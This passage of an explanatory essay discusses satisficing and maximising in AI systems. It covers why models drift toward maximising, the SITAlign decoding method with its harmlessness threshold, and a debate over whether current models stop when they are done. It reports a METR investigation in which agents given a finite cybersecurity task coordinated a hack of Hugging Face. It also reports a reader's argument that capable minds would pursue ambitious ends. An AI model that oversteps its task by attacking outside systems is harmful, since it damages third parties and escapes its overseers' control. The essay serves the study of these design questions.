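Another hypothesis is that training combined several goals by adding their scores in fixed proportions. If a unit of one goal can always replace a unit of another, putting all effort into one goal is often as good as dividing it. A model that learned to focus on one goal would do badly when the goals had to be balanced. Another possibility is that models fall back on maximising because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, normally treats more reward as better. A long and repetitive session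 might also gradually change a model's internal state, an effect the researchers cautiously compare to boredom or fatigue.

Further experiments could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could leave out the record of past actions, since the models can choose well from the current levels alone. If the drift then disappeared, copying would be the likely cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also propose showing the models only the levels, without any rewards.

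It would help to know how consistent the errors are. Anthropic has used a measure of incoherence that is 0 when a model makes the same error every time and 1 when its errors are random. A model that overfills the first level in some runs and the second in others makes partly random errors, even if it takes too much every time. A stable preference for one of the two quantities should produce the same error in each run.

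In these tasks the researchers chose the targets. Pihlakas and colleagues also quote a study by Seungpil Lee and three co-workers in which language models played slot machines. The models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own targets and bet sizes. Armstrong wanted a satisficer's threshold to depend on how easy its goal was to achieve, and this result is a reason for caution about letting a system set its own threshold. But because the models also controlled their bets, choosing their own targets may not have caused the additional bankruptcies.

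### A threshold for one goal and a maximum for another

Some engineers use "satisficing" for a method that still maximises. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which changes how a language model chooses its words without retraining it. In the main example, the model's answers should be as helpful as possible and harmless enough. Separate trained models score the answers for helpfulness, h, and harmlessness, s. SITAlign then looks for the probabilities π of the next word, or piece of a word, that

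maximise E[h] − β × D(π, π₀), subject to E[s] ≥ threshold.

π₀ stands for the probabilities the model would otherwise use, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π₀ and the new probabilities, and β sets how strongly the method discourages departures from the original model. At each step, the method considers ten candidates for the next piece of text and estimates how a finished answer beginning with each would score. It then makes the candidates with better scores more likely. Harmlessness gets a positive weight in this calculation only when the threshold constrains the choice.

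The researchers justified the threshold with a small test. They sorted answers by harmlessness score, on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked the language model GPT-4 to judge them. GPT-4 classified more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 as harmless, so the researchers concluded that raising the score further was often unnecessary. By the same judgment, though, up to one in ten answers that passed the threshold could still be harmful.

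In the main evaluation, GPT-4 compared SITAlign's answers with those of a baseline model. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% better than that of a rival method that maximises a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The rival did better on harmlessness. When the second goal was humour instead of harmlessness, SITAlign's advantage in helpfulness was about 10%. Raising the harmlessness threshold made the answers less helpful, while the gains in harmlessness levelled off.

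SITAlign does constrained maximisation, since it maximises the task subject to a threshold on harmlessness. Among the rules for the six paperclip plans, it is most like least effort and least change, except that those rules put the threshold on the task and minimise effort or change. An agent that maximised expected paperclips while keeping its change to the world at or below 20 would choose Lottery, with an average of 10, over Inspect, with 9.99. If the limit were a million, it would choose Delegate.

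The penalty for diverging from the original model makes unusual answers less likely, but a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh it. A quantiliser, by contrast, limits every answer to at most the same multiple of its original probability. The harmlessness threshold applies to an average, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones.

Unlike SITAlign, Simon's 1955 chooser had no primary goal to maximise. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimisation, in which a system improves an imperfect score so far that the real quality of its answers declines. Stopping at a threshold could plausibly prevent this for the harmlessness score, but not for helpfulness, which SITAlign still maximises.

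### Do current models stop when they are done?

Young (2026) is more optimistic about trained systems. In a February LessWrong post, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, he asks how a model could acquire a goal that it never finishes. He thinks this could happen through training on open-ended tasks, or through a reward that accumulates indefinitely with no penalty for time. He thinks training on limited tasks is very unlikely to produce a model with an unlimited goal of its own. That goal would have to persist after the task, outperform simpler habits during training and survive any penalty for wasted computation.

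He also rejects the worry about endless checking, arguing that "current models are satisficers" and don't seem to reason about removing the last bit of uncertainty. His evidence is an informal observation that models finish their tasks and stop. They could stop for other reasons, such as a habit of giving answers of ordinary length, so the observation doesn't show that they have a threshold. It does suggest that they don't check endlessly by default.

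Young's observation and the BioBlue results are compatible because they concern different models and different kinds of goal. A model asked for a letter can stop once it has written one, but a model that has to hold a quantity at a target level must respond again at every step, even if the response is to wait.

One reader replied that models stop mainly because they lack the ability to keep going. Their performance gets worse as the text they are working with grows, and they learn little from what happens during a task. On this view, a system with the same values and greater abilities would maximise. Young expects the pattern of stopping to continue. Neither offers a test, but one could compare models with similar training and different abilities on tasks where the result can always be improved.

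Even if a model stops at the end of a task, it may do drastic things before then. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents given a finite task, a cybersecurity test in July, coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Nobody had designed those agents as satisficers, so the incident doesn't test that design.

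Another reader of Young's post questioned whether a capable mind would ever be indifferent between two acceptable plans. A single reason to prefer one plan would break the tie, and a mind that cares about many things will usually have such a reason. The reader compared this to people who discover they live in a computer simulation. They would care about keeping the computer running, although neither evolution nor their upbringing had prepared them for that.

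If this is right, a trained system will seldom treat Button and Button-plus as equal, even when both make enough paperclips. It might prefer Button because it dislikes needless damage, or Button-plus because the extra change serves some other motivation. The reader went further and concluded that a capable mind would very likely do ambitious things, because it could nearly always think of something it preferred to leaving the world alone. But that preference would also have to outweigh any preference for doing only what people had asked.
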